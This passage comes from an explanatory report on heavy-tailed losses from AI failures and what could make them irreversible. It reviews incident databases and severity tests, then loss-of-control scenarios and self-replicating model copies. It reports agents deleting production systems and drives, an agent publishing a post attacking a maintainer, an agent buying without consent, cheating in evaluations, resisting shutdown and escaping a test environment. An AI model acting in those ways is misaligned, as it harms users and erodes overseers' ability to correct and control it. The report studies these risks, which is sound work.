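A tail fitted to smaller events can also underestimate the largest ones. Events larger than such a tail predicts are called dragon kings, and their size suggests that some additional mechanism produced them. The best evidence for them in the nuclear data comes from radiation releases. Wheatley and colleagues found 15 accidents that scored above 3.5 on a scale where each extra point means ten times as much radiation released. The curve fitted to the smaller releases predicts that about one of the 15 would reach 7.3. Four did (Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima and Kyshtym), and none of the others scored much above 5.

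A statistical test supported the existence of a separate group of runaway accidents, with a p-value of 0.04. The evidence was weaker for financial damage, with a p-value of about 0.1, partly because a large release does not always cause a large loss. Three Mile Island, for example, cost less than $3 billion. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) concludes more firmly that the largest nuclear accidents are dragon kings, although it acknowledges that its tests lose power when they use only the top 20 events.

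If AI failures included dragon kings, people could estimate α accurately from small failures and still greatly underestimate the chance of ruin. In the nuclear case, the gap between ordinary and runaway releases became visible only after several runaway accidents. But a dragon king has its own cause, which engineers may be able to find by studying how the system works before an accident happens.

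### Cascades in tightly coupled systems

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are unavoidable in some systems, however careful their operators are. The parts of these systems interact in ways that nobody foresees and are tightly coupled, meaning there is little time or slack to stop one failure from causing the next.

Cascades can produce a heavy tail, as in a simple model where each failure causes *k* further failures on average. If *k* is below 1, the average cascade contains 1/(1 − *k*) failures, which is two when *k* is 0.5, ten when it is 0.9 and a hundred when it is 0.99, and very large cascades are exponentially rare. When *k* reaches 1, cascade sizes follow a power law with α = 0.5. The tail depends on how readily failures spread, not on how often the first one happens.

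AI agents are more tightly coupled than chatbots. A chatbot's mistake usually has no effect until a person acts on it, and that person may notice it first. Agents can pass their output straight to other agents or to software that acts on it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* lists cascades among the risks of using many agents together. It describes an experiment in which two agents each correctly recognised a scam, but then agreed with each other instead of checking independently, and became overconfident about the safety of the system they were overseeing. The experiment shows how a safety check can fail, but it doesn't measure how close real networks of agents are to *k* = 1.

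### Shared components

Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of a serious AI failure in a given year. The average is ten failures a year, whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, a typical year has about ten, and a year with more than 30 is extremely rare. If all the companies depend on one model and fail only when it does, 99 years out of 100 have no failures and the remaining year has 1,000.

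*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose lead author works for an AI insurance company, cites an estimate that three providers supply the models for over 80% of deployments. A defect in one provider's model could therefore affect thousands of businesses at once. Human employees also share weaknesses, such as falling for fraudulent emails, but no single update changes all of them at the same time. But the 80% figure doesn't measure how large a shared failure would be. Customers of one provider may use different models, versions and safeguards, so a single flaw might leave many of them unaffected.

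Concentration can produce a power law even without a cascade. Maillart and Sornette trace the heavy tail of data breaches to the sizes of the organisations, because a few very large ones hold a great many records. Once thieves have broken in, they are about as likely to take many records as few. If a few AI models have most of the users, the harm from a flaw in a randomly chosen model would be just as uneven.

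In the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, a faulty update to shared security software disrupted many organisations. The resulting losses are poorly measured. Henderson and colleagues use a figure of $1.7 billion, while *Underwriting the Agent Economy* gives tens of billions for the United States alone. An error of that size in a few large events can change a fitted exponent considerably.

Staged release limits this kind of failure. If a provider sends an update to 1% of customers first and a flaw appears immediately, the other 99% never receive it, and a rollback returns the affected customers to the previous version. In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws, so that defenders could repair their systems before a wider release. Staged release does little against a flaw that stays hidden until everyone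 has the update, and a rollback does not reverse what the model has already done.

### Harm that spreads itself

Epidemics and computer worms spread from victim to victim, so the harm can grow exponentially until someone stops it. Let harm grow at rate *g*, so that after time *t* it is e^(*gt*) times its initial size. If people stop it at a constant rate λ, the chance that it is still spreading at time *t* is e^(−λ*t*). The chance that its final size is more than *x* times its initial size is then

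P(*X* > *x*) = *x*^(−λ/*g*)

This is a Pareto tail with α = λ/*g*. If harm doubles every day and defenders have a 50% chance of stopping it each day, α is 1. If attackers used AI to make it double twice a day and defenders got no faster, α would fall to 0.5.

AI could raise either rate. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that models like Mythos, with their safeguards disabled or bypassed, have found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Attackers could use such flaws to spread a worm, and defenders could use the same models to find and repair them first.

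People also change their behaviour as harm spreads. During the NotPetya malware attack, companies it had not yet reached switched off their computers to avoid infection. Henderson and colleagues give this as a reason their extrapolation may be too pessimistic. They compare it with COVID-19, where forecasting models that ignored changes in people's behaviour did worse. Such changes would limit an AI failure only if people noticed the spread in time and could do without the affected systems.

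### A system near a tipping point

Some systems stay safe over a wide range of conditions and then change abruptly when one quantity passes a critical value. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, applies this idea to AI with a model in which a quantity *c* varies at random. While *c* is below a critical value *c*₀, the system stays near a safe state and the loss is zero. Above *c*₀, the system jumps to a distant state, and a larger jump causes a larger loss. Perrier doesn't settle what *c* would be in practice, but suggests computing power, the system's degree of agency or the intensity of attacks on it.

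In Perrier's main example, the jump grows with the square root of the distance past the critical value *c*₀. If the loss is the size of the jump raised to the power *p*, the loss is proportional to (*c* − *c*₀)^(*p*/2). For the loss to exceed *y*, *c* must therefore pass *c*₀ by an amount proportional to *y*^(2/*p*). This means the loss has a Pareto tail only if *c* has one, which it would not if it followed a bell curve.

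The paper's theorem instead assumes that the jump is largest just past the critical value, *c*₀. A Pareto tail can then arise even if *c* has a thin tail, much as dividing 1 by a random number between 0 and 1 produces a Pareto tail. Under the theorem's assumption, even a slight overshoot could be disastrous, whereas if the loss grows with the distance past *c*₀, people can reduce it by limiting the overshoot.

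The model is theoretical, and Perrier does not fit it to data from AI systems. It shows how a threshold could produce a heavy tail, but not that AI has such a threshold. Perrier notes that test loss, a common measure of how well an AI model predicts new data, often improves smoothly as AI models grow. Harm could still rise abruptly if a slightly more capable system were the first able to get past a particular safeguard.

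## What do the records of AI failures show so far?

Several projects now collect AI failures, and together they hold thousands of cases. Measuring the losses in these cases would be the most direct way to find out how heavy the tail of the loss distribution is. But few entries state a loss in money or lives, and the projects define failure differently.

### What the databases count

The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers to submit cases, mostly from news reports, and its entry numbers reach at least 1,697. Incident 1697 concerns a former police officer in California who reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing and her romantic partners. The entry's title does not suggest that the system malfunctioned. The database therefore includes harmful uses of AI as well as AI malfunctions.

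Researchers at MIT use a language model to read these entries and rate each incident's severity separately for ten kinds of harm. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test in which two people with backgrounds in AI research independently rated ten incidents. Their severity ratings scored 0.31 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Several models matched the reviewers' later consensus at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other, but this is a low bar because the reviewers often disagreed. MIT also notes that language models can bunch their ratings in a narrow part of a scale. This would hide the extreme cases, which matter most for judging how severe failures can become.

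The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, looks for AI failures that never reach the news. Its Loss of Control Observatory collects screenshots and chat logs that people post on the social network X. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes a search of these posts for signs of scheming, defined as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and for related behaviour such as ignoring direct instructions. The search terms matched about 3.4 million posts between October 2025 and March 2026. A cheap language model discarded all but 183,420 of them, and a stronger model scored those that remained out of 9. A post could score 5 or more only if it contained clear evidence of misaligned or covert behaviour and a mundane error was a worse explanation. The researchers found 895 such posts, which came to 698 separate incidents after they merged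 duplicates.

Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, from 65 to 319, while posts that passed the first filter rose only 1.7-fold. More talk about scheming therefore doesn't fully explain the increase, although people may also have become better at documenting it. The observatory logged 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). July's total is about ten incidents a day, the same rate as in February and March. If the method stayed the same, the count fell sharply after March and rose again by July.

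The OECD runs its own monitor, which draws on news articles. A single entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), covers the observatory's entire July total of more than 300 incidents.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no catastrophic incidents. Most of the harm was minor or easy to reverse, because the agents worked mainly with code and data, which people can often restore from backups. But one coding agent deleted a company's entire production system, including two and a half years of student submissions. Another misread an instruction to clear a cache and erased a user's whole drive, including years of photographs and client work. The only incident to score 8 damaged no data. An agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library, and when the volunteer in charge rejected it, the agent published a blog post attacking him.

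The evaluation organisation METR keeps a smaller and more selective list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, of 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. Eighteen come from METR's own tests, in which it found more than 100 instances of cheating and kept only the most interesting. Another 21 come from Anthropic's published documents about its models. METR grades each case by how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent, with the top tier for agents that resist an active investigation or shutdown. The grades are therefore closer to a measure of recoverability than of how large the failure was. In none of the 44 cases did an agent effectively disable monitoring or erase its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. But METR cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

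### Fewer incidents per use, but larger losses?

Rising incident counts are hard to interpret when people are also using AI far more. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* tries to build an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer that employs the paper's lead author, built one index of incidents and another of usage for 2023 to 2025. Each index averages several data series that all start at 1.

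The incident index combines four series:

- entries on generative or advanced AI in the AI Incident Database
- OpenAI's published figures on content moderation
- Anthropic's published figures on banned accounts and reported content
- lawsuits over generative or advanced AI

The usage index combines the numbers of Google Gemini and ChatGPT users, daily ChatGPT messages, the amount of text and other data that models process, and business spending on access to models. Business spending counts twice, to balance the consumer figures. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.8 and the usage index 19.3, so incidents per unit of usage had fallen by about 80%.

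The incident index still falls, by between 69% and 89%, whichever single series is left out. It also falls in 35 of the 36 combinations that leave out two series. The exception leaves out both the incident database and the lawsuits, so only the companies' own figures remain, and the index rises to about 146. The paper attributes this rise partly to missing company data for 2023.

It is less clear what the ratio measures. A company that bans an account may have prevented harm, and it will ban more accounts if it looks harder for abuse. The lawsuits are allegations, and the database depends on what journalists choose to cover. Only one comparison uses incidents and usage from the same company. In that comparison, OpenAI's moderation figures rose by a factor of 5.1 from 2024 to 2025 while ChatGPT messages rose by a factor of 5.8, so the ratio fell by only about an eighth. The paper says the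 data are too noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions, and cautions that the ratio does not describe how losses are distributed.

The claim that the largest losses are growing rests on a series of examples, starting with Air Canada's chatbot in 2022. In 2025, Google faced a lawsuit from a Minnesota solar company that blamed false statements by Google's AI search feature for the loss of contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. According to the paper, some recent lawsuits over deaths are likely to settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars each.

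A larger record loss does not by itself show that the tail has become heavier, because more incidents make an extreme one more likely. With a Pareto tail, the typical size of the largest of *n* losses grows in proportion to *n*^(1/α). If the distribution stayed the same and the number of incidents rose by a factor of 3.8, as in the index, the typical largest loss would be 3.8 times as large with α = 1 and 14 times as large with α = 0.5. The increase from C$812 to tens of millions is far bigger than that, but the paper chose its cases as illustrations and gives no reason to think that Air Canada's was the largest AI loss of 2022. The later amounts are also mostly claims or forecasts, which courts may reduce or reject.

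An AI insurer has a financial interest in both findings, because fewer incidents make its policies cheaper to provide and the prospect of larger losses gives customers a reason to buy them. This interest doesn't make either finding wrong, and the paper describes its indices in enough detail for others to rebuild them.

The paper also predicts that private insurers will offer limited cover for AI catastrophes below about $50 billion and almost none above that, where governments would have to provide most of the money. That threshold applies to the insurance market, and society can recover from much larger losses. The United States recovered from COVID-19, which the paper estimates caused roughly $20 trillion in American losses, 400 times the insurance threshold. Estimates of a loss also depend on how much of the aftermath they include. In the paper's worst case, a disaster with about $100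 billion of direct damage wipes out several trillion dollars of economic output, partly because insurers suddenly withdraw cover and businesses stop adopting AI.

### How severe are the errors of language models?

Laboratory tests avoid some of the problems with incident records, because the researcher chooses the questions and sees every answer. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) asked each of 21 publicly downloadable language models 10,000 factual questions. The questions covered eight fields, including law, finance and biology, at five levels of difficulty. The hardest levels included questions designed to draw out invented answers.

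Other language models scored each answer from 0 to 4 in half-point steps. A correct answer scored 0, an imprecise answer that preserved the gist scored up to 1, and a confident fabrication scored 3.5 or 4. Three human experts independently scored a sample of 519 answers, and their averaged ratings were highly reliable. The language models' scores were less reliable, and in a separate check of answers they had scored at 2, a third of the scores were too high.

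Wang borrowed a formula from the study of earthquakes, which relates the number of events *N* at or above a magnitude *m* to the magnitude itself:

log₁₀ *N* = *a* − *bm*

The slope *b* measures how quickly errors become rarer as they become more severe, so a lower *b* means that a larger share of errors are severe. Models with similar error rates can have very different slopes, so a buyer can't tell from error rates alone which model makes severe errors more often. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both got about 59% of the questions wrong, but their slopes were 0.66 and 1.12 on severity scores calibrated to human judgement. Of the 210 pairs of models, 85 had similar error rates but clearly different slopes.

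Wang's method weakens the comparison by choosing a separate starting point on the scale for each model. In the language-model judges' results, the slope for DeepSeek-V3.2 describes all 5,548 of its errors, while the slope for Ministral-14B describes only the 231 that scored 2.5 or more. With a common starting point of 2.5, those judges' scores still give 27 clearly different pairs, but a starting point of 3 gives only two. The finding that larger models have heavier tails also depends on the starting point. The correlation between size and slope is strong when each model has its own starting point, but it reverses when all of them start at 0.5. Wang's explanation is that larger models' errors become less frequent faster over most of the scale but more slowly at the top.

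A stretched exponential best fitted the score distributions of 13 of the 21 models, a power law with a cutoff best fitted four, and an ordinary exponential best fitted the other four. A pure power law was not the best fit for any of them. Wang calls the distributions heavy-tailed only in the sense that most fall more slowly than an exponential over the eight positive scores. No answer can score above 4, so the test cannot show what happens far out in a tail.

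One of Wang's experiments tested whether small failures can predict large ones. Wang fitted the slope of the severity distribution to each model's errors on easy questions and used it to forecast the number of severe errors on hard ones. The forecasts ranked the models somewhat better than chance, but only four of the 21 came within a factor of 1.5 of the true number, and the other 17 were all too low. The forecasts failed because errors at every level of severity were more common on hard questions, although the slopes on easy and hard questions were similar on average.

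Severe errors also differed in kind from mild ones. The human experts classified 71% of the mildest errors in their sample as failures to recall a fact correctly and none as fabrications. Among the most severe, 14% were failures of recall and 39% were fabrications. A developer who studied only the mild errors would therefore learn little about why models invent things.

These scores are all for answers that nobody acted on. A fabricated court ruling does almost no harm if a lawyer checks it, while a slightly wrong dose could kill a patient. The harm depends on who uses the answer, what they do with it and whether anyone notices the mistake, so a model's slope is a poor guide to the distribution of losses from using it.

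### Can scores give a tail exponent?

To convert a severity score into a tail exponent, an analyst has to know how much worse each extra point is. Earthquake magnitudes come with an answer, because they are logarithms of a physical quantity. If each extra point meant *k* times as much harm, a slope of *b* would correspond to

α = *b* / log₁₀ *k*

With a slope of 1, α would be 1 if each additional point on the scale meant ten times as much harm, 0.5 if it meant a hundred times as much, and 3.3 if it meant twice as much. Neither Wang's scale nor the other scales used for AI incidents specify this multiplier, *k*.

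Shaffer Shane and colleagues intended the observatory's scores to help decide which incidents to investigate first, not to measure severity. The table nevertheless uses them as a measure of severity, with α calculated from the share of incidents at each level that also reach the next.

| Score | Incidents with at least this score | Share that reach the next score | α if each point means twice the harm | α if each point means ten times the harm |
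|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 698 | 26% | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 182 | 16% | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| 7 | 30 | 3% | 4.9 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 1 | none | – | – |

For most of the incidents, the average harm is finite under the first assumption and infinite under the second. The tail also seems to get lighter towards the top, but the scoring model's instructions may have caused this. The instructions were to choose the lower score when in doubt, and to give 7 or more only if a sceptical AI safety researcher would find the incident genuine and noteworthy.

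Recording losses in dollars would solve the problem of scale but not that of missing cases. Journalists are more likely to cover a severe failure than a mild one. If a failure ten times as severe were twice as likely to enter a database, the recorded failures would have an exponent about 0.3 lower than the true one, so a true α of 1 would look like 0.7. If companies hide their worst failures, that makes the tail look lighter than it is. Both probably happen, and nobody knows which has the larger effect.

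α describes only how severe failures are once they happen, so estimating it does not require a count of how often people use AI. Forecasting how many severe failures to expect, or comparing one year with another, does require that count. The usage index is a rough attempt at it, but the index comes mostly from consumer chatbots, while the largest losses may come from agents inside companies.

AI is also changing quickly, which limits how far back an analyst can go for data. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that the length of the tasks agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months, and would grow 64-fold in two years at that pace. Pooling the chatbot failures of 2023 with the agent failures of 2026 gives a bigger sample but mixes two different distributions.

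### How one disputed theft changes the tail

Even when a loss is well documented and has a dollar figure, it can be unclear whether AI caused it. Suppose hackers steal $6.3 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange after months of preparation, and one of their steps is to hijack one of the exchange's AI tools. One analyst might call this an AI failure, while another might object that the other steps needed no AI.

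Whether the theft counts as an AI failure makes a large difference to the estimated tail. The standard estimate of α from *n* losses above a minimum *m* is

α = *n* / Σ ln(*xᵢ*/*m*)

where *xᵢ* is the size of each loss. Suppose an analyst has 25 AI losses of more than $1 million, and the formula gives an α of 1.2. The mean loss is then $6 million, and about one loss in 36,000 would be as large as the imagined theft. If the analyst adds the theft as a 26th loss, α falls to 0.88. The mean becomes infinite, and about one loss in 2,200 would be that large.

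Attributing only part of the theft to AI makes little difference. If the analyst attributes a tenth of it to AI and enters $630 million, α is 0.95 and the mean is still infinite. The formula uses the logarithm of each loss, so whether the theft is included matters more than the share attributed to AI.

Excluding every loss that involved a human attacker would make the record more consistent, but it would also remove many of the events that could become very large. An analyst could instead publish two estimates, one for losses that AI caused by itself and one for losses in which it played any part. In either case, the analyst should decide which events count before looking at the data, because deciding after seeing each event's size could produce almost any estimate of how often very large losses occur.

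### What analysts do without tail data

When the records cannot show the tail, an analyst can assume one and add it to a model of ordinary losses. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, gives the example of a warehouse that replaces conventional machines with AI-driven robots. Records from the conventional machines supply a "lookalike" distribution for the robots' everyday performance. The analyst then allows a small probability ε that the outcome comes from a heavy-tailed distribution of extreme failures instead. The chance that a loss is at most *x* becomes

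*F*(*x*) = (1 − ε) *F*ordinary(*x*) + ε *F*extreme(*x*)

This type of model, called a mixture model, can represent a system that does better than its predecessor on most days but much worse on a few. Perrier suggests that AI could make minor faults rarer while adding a chance that a system goes straight from normal operation to a major failure, so operators get no warning from a minor fault first.

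Experts use judgement to choose ε, the share of failures that are extreme, and α, which sets how heavy the extreme tail is (a lower α means a heavier tail). Their choices can dominate the result. Suppose ordinary failures cost $10,000 on average, one failure in 1,000 is extreme, and the costs of extreme failures follow a Pareto distribution that starts at $1 million. The expected cost of a failure is then about $13,000 if α = 1.5, about $21,000 if α = 1.1, and infinite if α = 1.

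Perrier proposes that analysts revise these values as real data arrive, but data on extreme failures arrive slowly. If one failure in 1,000 is extreme, there is a 37% chance that the first 1,000 include none. Several thousand failures might include only a handful of extreme ones, too few to estimate α well. The model is useful mainly because experts who use it must state their assumptions about the tail, which others can then dispute.

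Someone using a mixture model still has to describe what an extreme failure would be. *Dark Speculation* argues that describing such failures is the harder problem, because people tend to infer future dangers only from past ones and no one has yet thought of many possible AI disasters. It proposes that one group write detailed catastrophe scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the likelihood and cost of each. The groups would repeat the process, and decision-makers would use the combined estimates.

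The US government already asks insurers to do part of this for terrorism. In one exercise, insurers had to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The instructions gave the street corner, the time, the amount of explosive and the direction of the wind. These details make the losses much easier to estimate, because an insurer can look up which of its customers have buildings or workers in the affected area.

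The detail is less useful for estimating a scenario's probability. Each added detail makes a scenario less likely, since all of them have to come true together, but it can also make the story more convincing. *Dark Speculation* recommends keeping the scenario writers and the underwriters independent. It predicts that the process will correct excessive fear as well as complacency, because implausible stories would receive low probabilities once someone had to spell them out. This depends on whether underwriters can recognise an implausible story about a technology with almost no history.

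Insurers have some precedent for pricing rare disasters with little data. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, they were pricing nuclear accidents remarkably accurately by the 1970s. But insurance policies normally limit the payout, so insurers don't need to know how much worse an accident could get once losses exceed that limit.

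## What would make an AI failure impossible to undo?

Even a complete record of AI losses would not show which of them people could reverse. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, places possible failures on two scales, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people a failure affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means both stopping the AI system from doing more and halting the process it has already set off.

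Stix and colleagues distinguish three degrees of failure. In a deviation, an AI system does some harm but people can easily contain it. For example, a user asked OpenAI's agent Operator only to find the cheapest option for a purchase, but it bought the item without asking, although OpenAI had trained it to seek consent before irreversible actions. A bounded loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Stix and colleagues set the line between these two degrees at $1.4 billion in damage, a threshold they took from a US government assessment of national risks and adjusted for inflation. A strict loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity, as extinction would.

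### Twelve scenarios on one scale

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, but only 12 had an outcome specific enough to estimate its cost in dollars. They converted each estimate into a score from 0 ($1) to 100 ($550 trillion), with every tenfold rise in cost adding about 7 points.

| Outcome | Estimated cost | Score | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system hacks financial systems and steals billions | $3 billion | 64 | Bounded |
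| An email assistant gradually makes its users anxious and distrustful | $6.3 billion a year | 66 | Bounded |
| AI systems cause months of blackouts in the US and EU | $2.3 trillion | 84 | Bounded |
| A military AI misreads Chinese manoeuvres and starts a regional conflict | $5.5 trillion | 86 | Bounded |
| A security AI locks administrators out of American infrastructure | $13.3 trillion | 89 | Bounded |
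| A biological attack costs as much as COVID-19 | $14.4 trillion | 89 | Bounded |
| People shut down a network of automated companies, and decades of economic dislocation follow | $16.7 trillion | 90 | Bounded |
| A pandemic kills 25–35% of humanity | $120 trillion | 96 | Bounded |
| Humans go extinct (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion | 100 | Strict |

The table has one column of scores because Stix and colleagues used the same dollar figure for severity and persistence. They explain that the scenarios rarely contain enough detail to price persistence separately, and that harm which is harder to interrupt usually costs more. But this puts every scenario on the diagonal of their graph, which has no place for a low-cost failure that nobody can reverse or a ruinous one that ends within a week. The pandemic that kills a quarter or more of humanity scores less than five points from extinction,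 although humanity could recover from the pandemic. They list failures with mismatched severity and persistence as a subject for future research. They also leave out permanent disempowerment without extinction, because it is too uncertain to price.

Interrupting harm is also different from repairing it. Stix and colleagues compare interruption to stopping a row of dominoes partway, which does not stand the fallen ones up again. If an agent erases an archive in one second and then stops, there is nothing left to interrupt, and without a backup the archive is permanently lost. To judge whether a failure is recoverable, people have to ask what they would need to repair it and whether they would still have it afterwards.

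### How Viking 1 lost its means of repair

In 1982, a small mistake permanently cut off contact with NASA's Viking Lander 1, which had been working on Mars since 1976. Three of its four batteries had lost much of their capacity, so engineers sent it instructions for a new way of charging them. As Yudkowsky recounts in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. Without a correctly pointed antenna, the lander could not receive another update to fix the mistake.

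An earlier failure had removed the lander's margin for such an error. Mudgway (1983), in *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission*, explains that one of its two radio receivers had already failed and the other was permanently connected to the main antenna. The mission continued, but all contact in both directions now depended on the program that kept that antenna pointed at Earth. (Yudkowsky writes that the antenna pointed at the Viking orbiter, but controllers had switched off the orbiter's transmitters in August 1980.)

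Engineers sent commands to Viking Lander 1 for four months, based on studies of what might have gone wrong. According to JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983), they then planned two last attempts. On 5 May 1983 they would listen for a transmission that the lander was programmed to start without a command from Earth. A week later they would command the lander to switch to different transmitter components, in case some had failed. They never regained contact. The loss was modest, since the lander had already worked for six years, but it was irreversible because the fault had damaged the only channel through which anyone could have repaired the lander.

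People correct an AI system by reading its logs to see what it did, then restricting its permissions, retraining it or switching it off. A system with access to those controls could disable them deliberately or by an ordinary error, as the Viking update did. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) cites recent research in which AI systems deceived people and resisted shutdown. But in METR's 44 documented incidents, no agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased its logs. The warning signs are therefore attempts, and there is no public case in which people permanently lost the ability to correct an AI system.

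The remedy is to keep at least one means of correction out of the system's reach, and to treat the loss of a backup as an emergency even when everything still works. Stix and colleagues recommend giving an AI system only the permissions its task requires. For example, an agent that sorts email does not need permission to change its own monitoring software.

### Copies spread beyond recall

A developer can correct or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot do this for copies outside its control. Copies can spread if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), if someone steals them, or if the AI system copies itself. Most copies may do no harm, but if people later discover a dangerous flaw, they cannot fix every copy.

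A standard model of population growth shows why early action matters. Suppose that each running copy gives rise to new ones at rate *b*, and that defenders find and remove each copy at rate *d*. If *d* is at least as high as *b*, the defenders eventually remove them all. If *b* is higher, the chance that they ever do so, starting from *n* copies, is

(*d*/*b*)ⁿ

This is the formula for the gambler's ruin, where ruin means that the defenders have removed every copy. If copies multiply twice as fast as defenders remove them, the defenders have a 50% chance of removing them all when starting against one copy, and about a one in 1,000 chance when starting against ten.

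The model assumes that defenders find each copy independently, which could be too pessimistic if finding one copy reveals the rest. Running a large model also takes a lot of computing power, which data centre owners can notice and cut off. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments track computing resources, among other measures, and reports that researchers have found warning signs of autonomous replication in advanced models. The OpenAI models that escaped a test environment in July 2026 showed that containment can fail, but surviving while people search for every copy would be much harder than escaping.

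### Harm outruns the response

Some harm could be stopped in principle, but not in the time available. If harm doubles at a steady pace and people first notice it at a thousandth of the level beyond which recovery is impossible, they have about ten doublings left to stop it. That is about ten months if it doubles every month and ten hours if it doubles every hour.

Stix and colleagues estimated the cost of two pandemic scenarios, one of which comes from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. In it, an AI secretly prepares and releases a contagious virus. Even with help from friendly superintelligent systems, people need months or years to deploy a vaccine, because clinical trials and manufacturing take longer than designing one. Better AI on the defenders' side would therefore not always shorten the response by much, and the attacking AI might do further harm in the meantime.

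When a failure spreads faster than people can fix it, they need to slow the spread before they can end it. If infections doubled every week and a vaccine took a year, even a warning at the first case would come too late, because infections would exceed the world's population after 33 weeks. Isolation and protective equipment can lengthen the doubling time while people work on the vaccine. Engineers can do the same with software by limiting how fast an agent may act or by delaying deletions for a day.

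The evidence from 2025 and 2026 involves far smaller failures. In one case, a coding agent misread an instruction and erased a user's drive before anyone could intervene. A backup would have made that loss reversible, but deaths caused by an AI failure could not be undone.

### Switching off costs too much

People may keep the ability to switch off an AI system but become so dependent on it that they never do. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity could lose control in this way even if AI abilities never jump suddenly and no AI seeks power.

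They argue that economies and governments serve people for two reasons. One is that people deliberately influence them, by voting or by choosing what to buy. The other is that economies and governments need human work. Companies need employees and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and content. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American economic output, and the share that goes to workers has stayed near 60% for over a century. If AI did most of the work, the second reason would weaken, and people would also have less money and leverage to influence companies and governments.

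Competition would drive the process. Companies that insisted on close human supervision would lose business to those that did not, and governments would face similar pressure from rival states. People would stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, so fewer of them could take the work back later. Meanwhile, the economy might grow quickly and each AI system might do exactly what its owner asked, so people might see no failure that needed a response.

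Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on governments to protect people if the economy stopped doing so would move the problem from the economy to the state. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on the state for their living, while the state would no longer depend on their work or taxes. They call people's eventual loss of influence "effectively irreversible" because those who wanted to reverse it would have lost the economic and political means to do so.

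A shutdown can be possible and still very hard to choose, as with the network of automated companies in the table. Stix and colleagues priced that shutdown at $16.7 trillion by assuming that world output would fall by 15%, as it did between 1929 and 1932. They consider this estimate conservative because the scenario involves decades of dislocation. The world economy recovered from the Depression, so a loss of that size need not be permanent. But officials would have to impose it deliberately, against the wishes of everyone who profits from the network. A shutdown becomes impossible when people could not survive without the system, or when those who want it off no longer have the power to order it.

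So far this is an argument about incentives, with little direct evidence that the process has advanced much. Workers' share of the American economy has been stable, which suggests that the process had barely begun when Kulveit and colleagues wrote. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long interruption could give people time to rebuild lost skills and institutions, if they still wanted to.

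Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of the economy and of major company decisions, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and taxing AI revenue to support human participation. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because people will have a reason to evade any limit that reduces profit, and a country that limits AI when others don't may fall behind. As a narrower precaution, hospitals, power companies and government offices could practise working without AI, so that they know what they would lose by switching it off.

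### Power or values become entrenched

An AI failure could also become impossible to undo if a ruler, a small group or an AI system took charge and could no longer be removed. This differs from the gradual scenario, in which perhaps nobody is in charge. Even dictators have needed soldiers and police, who can refuse orders or join a revolt. Kulveit and colleagues argue that automated security forces would remove this check, and that AI surveillance could let a government stop protests before they began. In the past, oppressive systems that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed because they depended on people, but a state that ran on AI might not depend on them.

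States that live on oil revenue instead of taxes are cited as a partial precedent, because they tend to respond less to their citizens. But Iran and Libya both had revolutions despite large oil revenues, so financial independence alone has not made governments permanent. The argument depends on AI replacing the people who enforce a ruler's orders as well as the taxpayers who fund the government.

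Values can become fixed too, if whoever holds power controls what the next generation learns or trains AI systems to preserve a particular set of beliefs. Kulveit and colleagues quote Bostrom's observation that such an outcome might take a long time to arrive, even though early choices determine whether it does. People could therefore miss their last good chance to change course long before they suffer much harm. Keeping people in positions where they can refuse orders, and keeping elections that can remove a government, would preserve the ability to correct mistakes even if nobody could predict what they would be.

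### Too few people survive to rebuild

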